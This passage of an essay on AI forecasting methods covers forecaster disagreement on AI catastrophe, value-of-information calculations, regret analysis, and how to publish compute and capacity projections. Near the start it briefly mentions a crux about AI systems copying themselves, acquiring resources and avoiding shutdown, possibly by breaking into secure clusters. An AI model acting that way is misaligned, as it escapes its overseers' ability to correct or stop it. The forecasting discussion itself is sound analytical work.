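After two months of this, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved substantially towards the other. One of the most useful cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

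This crux mattered to both groups because each would respond to a different answer. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would take a demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a capability appearing. Most of the other questions mattered mainly to one side. Progress on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) ranked high for the concerned group, while the sceptics cared more about lethal new technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power.

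The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely damage humanity within 1,000 years, for example through extinction or a major fall in population. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon such damage might happen, although this question also covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100.

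The study had only 22 participants, selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how much AI experts in general differ from superforecasters. But it is good evidence that discussion alone doesn't always lead informed people to agree. Pooling the two groups' forecasts would have hidden their disagreement. The logarithmic pool, which for a single event is the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7% for the two groups' medians, while the linear pool gives 10%. A government told that experts put the risk at 1.7% might act very differently from one told 10%.

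### Which questions would settle a dispute

A crux can be important to one forecaster without bringing two of them together, so it helps to measure the two effects separately. The code that the institute published as *adversarial-collab* relies on a library for both, which it abbreviates as VOI and VOD, for value of information and value of discrimination. There are several ways to calculate them. A simple version of the first is the amount by which a forecaster expects an answer to move her:

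expected shift = p × |forecast if yes − forecast now| + (1 − p) × |forecast if no − forecast now|

Here p is her own probability that the answer will be yes. A simple version of the second is the amount by which the answer should narrow the gap between two sides:

gap closed = gap now − [q × gap if yes + (1 − q) × gap if no]

The two sides may disagree about how likely a yes is, so q is the average of their probabilities.

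Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI capacity will exceed 200 GW in 2030, and another gives an 80% chance. They consider two questions that will have answers by the end of 2027.

| | Does AI revenue reach a stated level? | Does a large state ban new data centres? |
|---|---|---|
| Low forecaster's probability of yes | 20% | 50% |
| Her forecast after yes, or after no | 30%, or 5% | 2%, or 18% |
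| High forecaster's probability of yes | 70% | 50% |
| His forecast after yes, or after no | 92%, or 52% | 63%, or 97% |
| Her expected shift | 8 points | 8 points |
| His expected shift | 17 points | 17 points |
| Gap closed | 16 points | 0 points |

Both questions are equally informative for each forecaster, but only the one about revenue should bring their forecasts closer together. The forecasters expect different answers to it, so one of them will be surprised and revise their forecast a lot. Learning whether there will be a ban would move both forecasts in the same direction, down if there is one and up if there isn't, and the average gap would stay at 70 points. An investor working alone could usefully study either question, but someone trying to reconcile the two forecasts should study revenue.

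The table can also be used to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Her two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to her current forecast. The low forecaster's revenue answers are consistent, since 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%, her current forecast. People who skip this check can easily exaggerate how open they are to changing their minds.

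A crux is only useful if both sides agree on what would count as a yes. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, one reader wondered whether the question about AI copying itself meant that spare copies would start up when someone switched one off, or that the system could break into secure computing clusters and run across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Two forecasters who read the question in these different ways could give the same probability and still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened.

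### Choosing without an agreed forecast

If a decision is due before anyone has resolved the cruxes, the analyst can compare the available plans under each forecast instead of combining the forecasts first. The invented example below shows a power company's expected profits, in billions of dollars, under each of the two forecasts. Regret is how much less a plan earns than the best plan under the same forecast.

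| Plan | If AI capacity is near 100 GW | If AI capacity is near 400 GW | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for 100 GW | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| Build for 200 GW | −3 | 24 | 16 |
| Build for 100 GW and buy land and permits to expand | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| Build for 400 GW | −20 | 40 | 30 |

The expandable plan is better than building for 200 GW, the median of both pools, whichever forecast is right. It also has the smallest possible regret. A company maximising its average profit would choose it too, as long as it gives the high forecast a probability between 13% and 77%. Two managers who put that probability at 20% and 70% can therefore build without settling their disagreement.

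The expandable plan depends on noticing in time which forecast is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations would trigger a reassessment. Their examples for AI policy are systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would count against scenarios where advanced AI is far away. The power company might use the number of data centres that have paid deposits as its trigger.

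A serious objection to this method is that whoever chooses the scenarios largely determines the plan. Suppose we add a third case, in which capacity is near 400 GW but new rules prevent any later expansion. The four plans would then earn 12, 24, 9 and 40. The expandable plan's maximum regret would rise from 8 to 31, and building for 200 GW would now have the smallest maximum regret, even though it was worse than the expandable plan in both original cases.

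Counting scenarios can mislead because the count depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that if seven out of nine scenarios show a need for a new power plant, building it might be a safe bet. But an analyst can turn two high-demand scenarios into seven by varying details that don't affect the result. Seven out of nine is a probability of 78% only if all nine are equally likely, which scenario writers rarely claim.

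Preset scenarios can also distort the forecasts themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*... criticises a survey that asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, with no option to reject all three. A respondent who expected less progress than the slow scenario would still have had to choose one of the three, and readers could mistake that choice for agreement.

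Assigning rough probabilities to the scenarios makes the choice of plan less sensitive to adding another one. If the power company's two original forecasts are equally likely to be right, the expandable plan has the highest average profit unless the chance that new rules would block expansion, given high demand, is above 74%. Anyone who wants to reject the plan because of those rules should have to argue that the chance is that high, whereas under the regret method just describing the rules was enough to change the answer.

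## How to publish competing projections without misleading readers

People who quote a comparison of forecasts usually repeat the headline figures and leave out the notes, so an analyst who publishes several projections together should put the information readers need beside each number.

### What each projection should carry

The entry below is invented, but its figures are plausible. It describes a forecast by a research group paid by banks to study data centres.

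| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and definition | Power that AI data centres worldwide can draw at the end of 2030; includes cooling, excludes non-AI computing |
| Status and date | Forecast, published on 1 December 2026 with data up to 30 September |
| Purpose | Helping banks set limits on data-centre loans; contains no planning margin |
| Median and range | 160 GW, with an 80% chance of 95–270 GW |
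| Conditions | Taiwan keeps exporting chips and no large country bans new data centres; 90% chance that both hold |
| Main assumptions | Chip output grows 20% a year after 2027; chips last six years (if they last four, the median is 135 GW) |
| Funder | Three banks that lend to data-centre developers |
| Previous forecast | 140 GW, in June 2026 |
| Reason for the change | 12 GW from higher chip shipments; 8 GW from including cooling at leased sites |

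The conditions need a probability because the 80% range applies only if they hold. Under those conditions, the group gives capacity a 90% chance of exceeding 95 GW. If the conditions have a 90% chance of holding, and a chip embargo or a ban would keep capacity below 95 GW, the overall chance of exceeding 95 GW is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

An explanation of a revised forecast should separate new evidence from new definitions. A reader who saw only the old and new medians would think the forecasters now expect the industry to build 20 GW more. But 8 GW of that increase comes from counting cooling, which the old forecast left out.

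The next table, also invented, compares this forecast with two others after conversion to the same units.

| | Banks' research group | Electricity planner | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 160 GW | 260 GW | 400 GW |
| What the figure is | Median forecast | Scenario, including non-AI computing | 90% quantile |
| Purpose | Loan limits | Planning power lines | Sizing a monitoring scheme |
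| AI capacity in 2030 | Median of 160 GW | 182 GW in the scenario | Median of 240 GW |
| 80% range | 95–270 GW | None | 144–400 GW |
| Main condition | No chip embargo or ban | Governments carry out announced policies | Governments don't slow AI development |
| Funder | Banks | Electricity customers | Philanthropic donors |

The highest published figure is 2.5 times the lowest, but the safety institute's median is only 1.5 times the banks' median. The planner's 182 GW is still a scenario after conversion, so it shouldn't appear in a column of medians.

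Resources for the Future, a US research institute, publishes comparisons like this for energy outlooks from oil companies, governments and international agencies. The outlooks use different units, count different fuels and start from different estimates of current consumption. The institute's researchers convert them to one unit and apply the same counting rules to all of them. Depending on the rule, 1,000 TWh of wind power counts as 3.6 exajoules, the energy in the electricity itself, or about 9.5 exajoules, the energy in the fuel that a power station with 38% efficiency would have burned to produce it. The researchers also group scenarios by their policy assumptions, which separates those that meet a climate target from those that continue current trends.

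Finally, they adjust for different starting points:

adjusted projection = published projection × (reference figure for the base year / publisher's figure for the base year)

If a publisher estimates that the world had 36 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2026, and the reference figure is 30 GW, the publisher's 2030 projection of 180 GW is scaled down to 150 GW. This adjustment is correct if the 6 GW gap comes from a difference in definitions. But if the publisher has found data centres that everyone else missed, the adjustment discards that information. A comparison should therefore show both the original and adjusted figures.

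### Epoch AI's count of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) documents its method thoroughly, but its labels are easy to misread. It projects how many notable AI models, such as those that are highly cited or state of the art, will need more than a given number of operations to train. Lawmakers use such thresholds to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train as a possible systemic risk.

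Epoch AI varies three inputs. The first is investment in the largest training run, which, combined with estimates of chip prices and training time, determines how much compute that run uses. The second is the number of models with more than a tenth of that compute, which indicates how closely other developers follow the leader. The third is the total number of notable models per year. Epoch AI adjusts the historical distribution of compute across models to fit the first two inputs, draws the projected number of models from the adjusted distribution, and counts how many exceed the threshold.

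| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, in total | 61 | 235 | 528 |

A regulator can use the totals to plan its staffing. Between 2027 and 2030, the number of models above 10²⁶ operations grows by about 17 a year in the conservative case, 68 in the median case and 149 in the aggressive one. If reviewing a model takes half a staff-year, the regulator would need about 9, 34 or 75 reviewers.

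The regulator could also raise the threshold over time. If the rules covered only models trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, the regulator would have 3, 11 or 56 new models to review in 2030. But better algorithms would let developers train increasingly capable models below the threshold.

The labels are less helpful. "Conservative" here means a low count, which is the riskier assumption for a regulator deciding how many people to hire. Epoch AI describes the "median" case as a continuation of historical trends, but the label suggests that the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower. Epoch AI also lowered that case's 2030 investment figure from about $300 billion to $200 billion because the original implied too much electricity use.

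The 80% confidence intervals in the charts cover only uncertainty about hardware prices and performance, the length of training runs, and the historical spread of compute. They leave out uncertainty about the three inputs in the table. The interval around 235 therefore applies only if investment and the two model counts follow the median case, and it doesn't mean that Epoch AI gives an 80% chance of a count in that range.

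Epoch AI calls the outer cases "plausible extremes" without giving their probabilities. The conservative case sets all three inputs low at once. If each input had a 10% chance of being that low, and the three were independent and equally influential, the result would be near the 1% quantile. If they always rose and fell together, it would be the 10% quantile. According to an appendix, training alone in the aggressive case would need about 700 GW in 2030. This is more than twice the AI Futures Project's later estimate for all AI capacity. Epoch AI considers this "plausible but unlikely", and that judgement belongs beside the figure of 528.

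A regulator's own count could also be higher than Epoch AI's. When Epoch AI made its projection, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10²³ operations, but only 156 of them were notable. Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once, while EU guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

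Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about how to publish competing projections. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The IPCC gave none of them a probability and advised researchers to use scenarios from several families in most analyses.

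The climate scientist Stephen Schneider disagreed, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people who want to combat global warming first have to assess how likely it is. Supporters of probabilities also warned that if experts didn't provide them, politicians would make up their own. Grubler and Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC's scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

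*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) develops this reply. Scientists can use temperature records to estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Future emissions are harder to estimate because they depend on economies and technologies that influence one another and may develop differently this century than last. Experts also tend to underestimate uncertainty, and decision-makers tend to trust whichever probabilities fit their own values.

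AI forecasts can influence some of the quantities they predict. An analyst can estimate a chip's power use from measurements, but how much companies invest in 2030 depends partly on the forecasts they read.

People treated one climate scenario as the likely one even though the scenarios were published without probabilities. RCP8.5, a later pathway with very high emissions, became widely known as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* that this presented a worst case as the most likely outcome. They considered warming of about 3°C by 2100 more plausible and wanted experts to give the scenarios probabilities.

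Other climate scientists disagreed about how much this mattered. Michael Mann called the commentary itself misleading in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the term but called doing so "just not very substantive". In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 as "neither problematic nor misleading". They had argued that it matched cumulative emissions so far. Hausfather and Peters answered that newer scenarios with lower emissions matched those cumulative emissions better.

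Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that the IPCC should say RCP8.5 isn't among the most likely scenarios, but they opposed a single set of probabilities for all of them. Someone building flood defences that will last more than 50 years has to consider unlikely rises in sea level too, and a best estimate could give them false confidence. A publisher of AI forecasts can likewise label a case unlikely without knowing whether its probability is 5% or 10%.

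In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged the old high-emission pathway implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Donald Trump responded that a UN climate committee had admitted its "projections" were wrong (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), treating a scenario as a failed forecast.

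According to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, even the lowest-emission scenario in the new set no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century, and the highest could still lead to more than 4°C by 2100. Harvey (2026), in *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, quotes van Vuuren as saying that "we are in a much worse situation" than 15 years ago. A publisher who withdraws a scenario should therefore use the same announcement to explain why and to describe how the rest of the range changed. Pielke notes that the new high scenario is meant for exploration and not as a reference case. Publishers should state this in its label.

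### Deciding without exact probabilities

Lempert and colleagues suggest starting with a policy and looking for the conditions under which it fails. Analysts can simulate thousands of possible futures and sort them by whether the policy works. They then calculate how likely the futures in which it fails would have to be to justify another policy.

Suppose a regulator is choosing between 34 reviewers, enough for Epoch AI's median case, and 75, enough for its aggressive case. Each reviewer costs $200,000 a year, and each unreviewed model causes an expected $1 million of harm. The larger team costs $8.2 million more a year. In the aggressive case, it reviews 81 more models, which prevents an expected $81 million of harm. If these two cases are the only possibilities, the larger team is worth its extra cost when the aggressive case has a probability above about 10%. The regulator therefore only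 needs to know whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

This method is less useful to a bank setting the interest rate on a loan, because the rate depends directly on the probability of default. According to research reported by EDHEC, a business school that studies climate risk for investors, scenarios without probabilities are of limited use for decisions that balance risk and return. Lempert and colleagues concede that ordinary probability forecasts are probably better for well-understood problems, or where few precautions are available. They also acknowledge that the results are partly subjective, because analysts have to choose which futures to simulate.

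One solution is to give probabilities within each scenario. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) see scope for combining such conditional probabilities with scenarios, because people's reactions to forecasts are so hard to predict. Epoch AI already gives its intervals this way, but its charts would be clearer if each interval had a label such as "80% range if investment follows this path". Publishers should also give the probability of the path itself or say that they have no estimate of it.

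The Bank of England's fan charts show a central forecast surrounded by shaded bands for different probabilities. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended abolishing them. He found that they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't explain more directly. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast, because scenarios can show why policymakers are worried and how they might respond.

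AI forecasters can follow part of this advice. Readers learn more from a scenario in which power shortages delay data centres than from a wide grey band. But the Bank can calculate a range from its long record of past errors, while many AI publishers give no range. Those publishers should add scenarios and state an 80% range in words.

Two international reports from 2026 describe AI's possible paths to 2030 mainly through scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Separating a stall from a slowdown makes the OECD's version more useful to someone planning for weak progress, because the two would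 have different consequences.

Neither report assigns probabilities to its paths. A reader who treated the paths as equally likely would infer a one in three chance of slower progress from the safety report and a one in two chance from the OECD's. It would help to state that the paths aren't equally likely, even if the experts couldn't agree on numbers.

### Common faults

An editor can find several of these problems without knowing much about AI.

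| Fault | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting a scenario as a forecast | "Would" becomes "will", or the scenario's name disappears | Put the main condition in the same sentence as the number |
| Taking the middle case for the likeliest | There are three cases without probabilities, but later calculations use only the middle one | Give probabilities, or say that the middle case has no special status |
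| Giving a range without a probability | The text says "between 60 and 500" without saying how surprising 600 would be | State the chance of a result inside the range |
| Changing a definition silently | Figures for past years change between editions | Recalculate the old forecast under the new definition |

The middle case can even be the least likely of the three, for example if experts are divided between a low and a high model.

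An unannounced change of definition can mislead readers. Epoch AI projected 61 notable models for 2025 if it counted only those with known training compute, and 88 if it counted all of them. A publisher that switched from the first definition to the second between editions would report a 44% increase even if developers had released exactly the same models. Epoch AI explains the difference between these two counts, but not why it extends the same 18% growth trend to 140 models in 2030 in one place and 162 in another.

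### Deciding in advance when to revise

A forecaster can always find a reason to wait for more data before changing a published number. This is harder if the forecaster has said in advance what would trigger a revision. Sarma and colleagues include AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks among their triggers, and they link the indicators to watch to the main disagreements. For example, the share of AI research that AI can do is evidence about whether progress will accelerate, and productivity statistics about how quickly businesses are adopting AI.

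They don't want these observations to trigger policies automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A publisher can still commit to revising a forecast automatically, since an unnecessary revision only creates some extra work.

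The trigger has to be more precise than "software projects lasting several weeks". It should specify the measurement, the threshold, who measures it, and the deadline for a new forecast. The two examples below are invented.

A publisher forecasts AI capacity in 2030. It also expects all the AI chips sold by the end of 2027 to need 75 GW, with an 80% chance of 58–97 GW. If Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2027 falls outside that range, the publisher will issue a new 2030 forecast within 60 days.

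This trigger has a 20% chance of going off even if the publisher's probabilities are right, so crossing a threshold doesn't prove the forecast wrong. To decide how far to revise, the publisher can compare its model with a rival. Suppose the rival model has a central forecast of 105 GW, close to what DIGITIMES's shipment figures imply, and the same spread on a log scale. The chance of a result above 97 GW would be about 65% under the rival model and 10% under the publisher's. If the publisher had considered the two models equally likely, such a result should raise the probability it gives the rival from 50% to about 87%.

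**Capability.** A safety institute forecasts when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers. It will publish a new date within 30 days if METR or another independent evaluator reports, by 30 June 2027, that a model has an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours. The test must include at least 20 tasks longer than 40 hours. The institute will also publish a new date if the best model measured by then has an 80% time horizon below 10 hours.

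Requiring long tasks avoids the problem METR had with measurements above 16 hours. Without the lower threshold, the trigger could only move the date earlier. The institute should also review its forecast if nobody has published a suitable measurement by the deadline. Otherwise an outdated forecast could remain in place just because no one had tested it.
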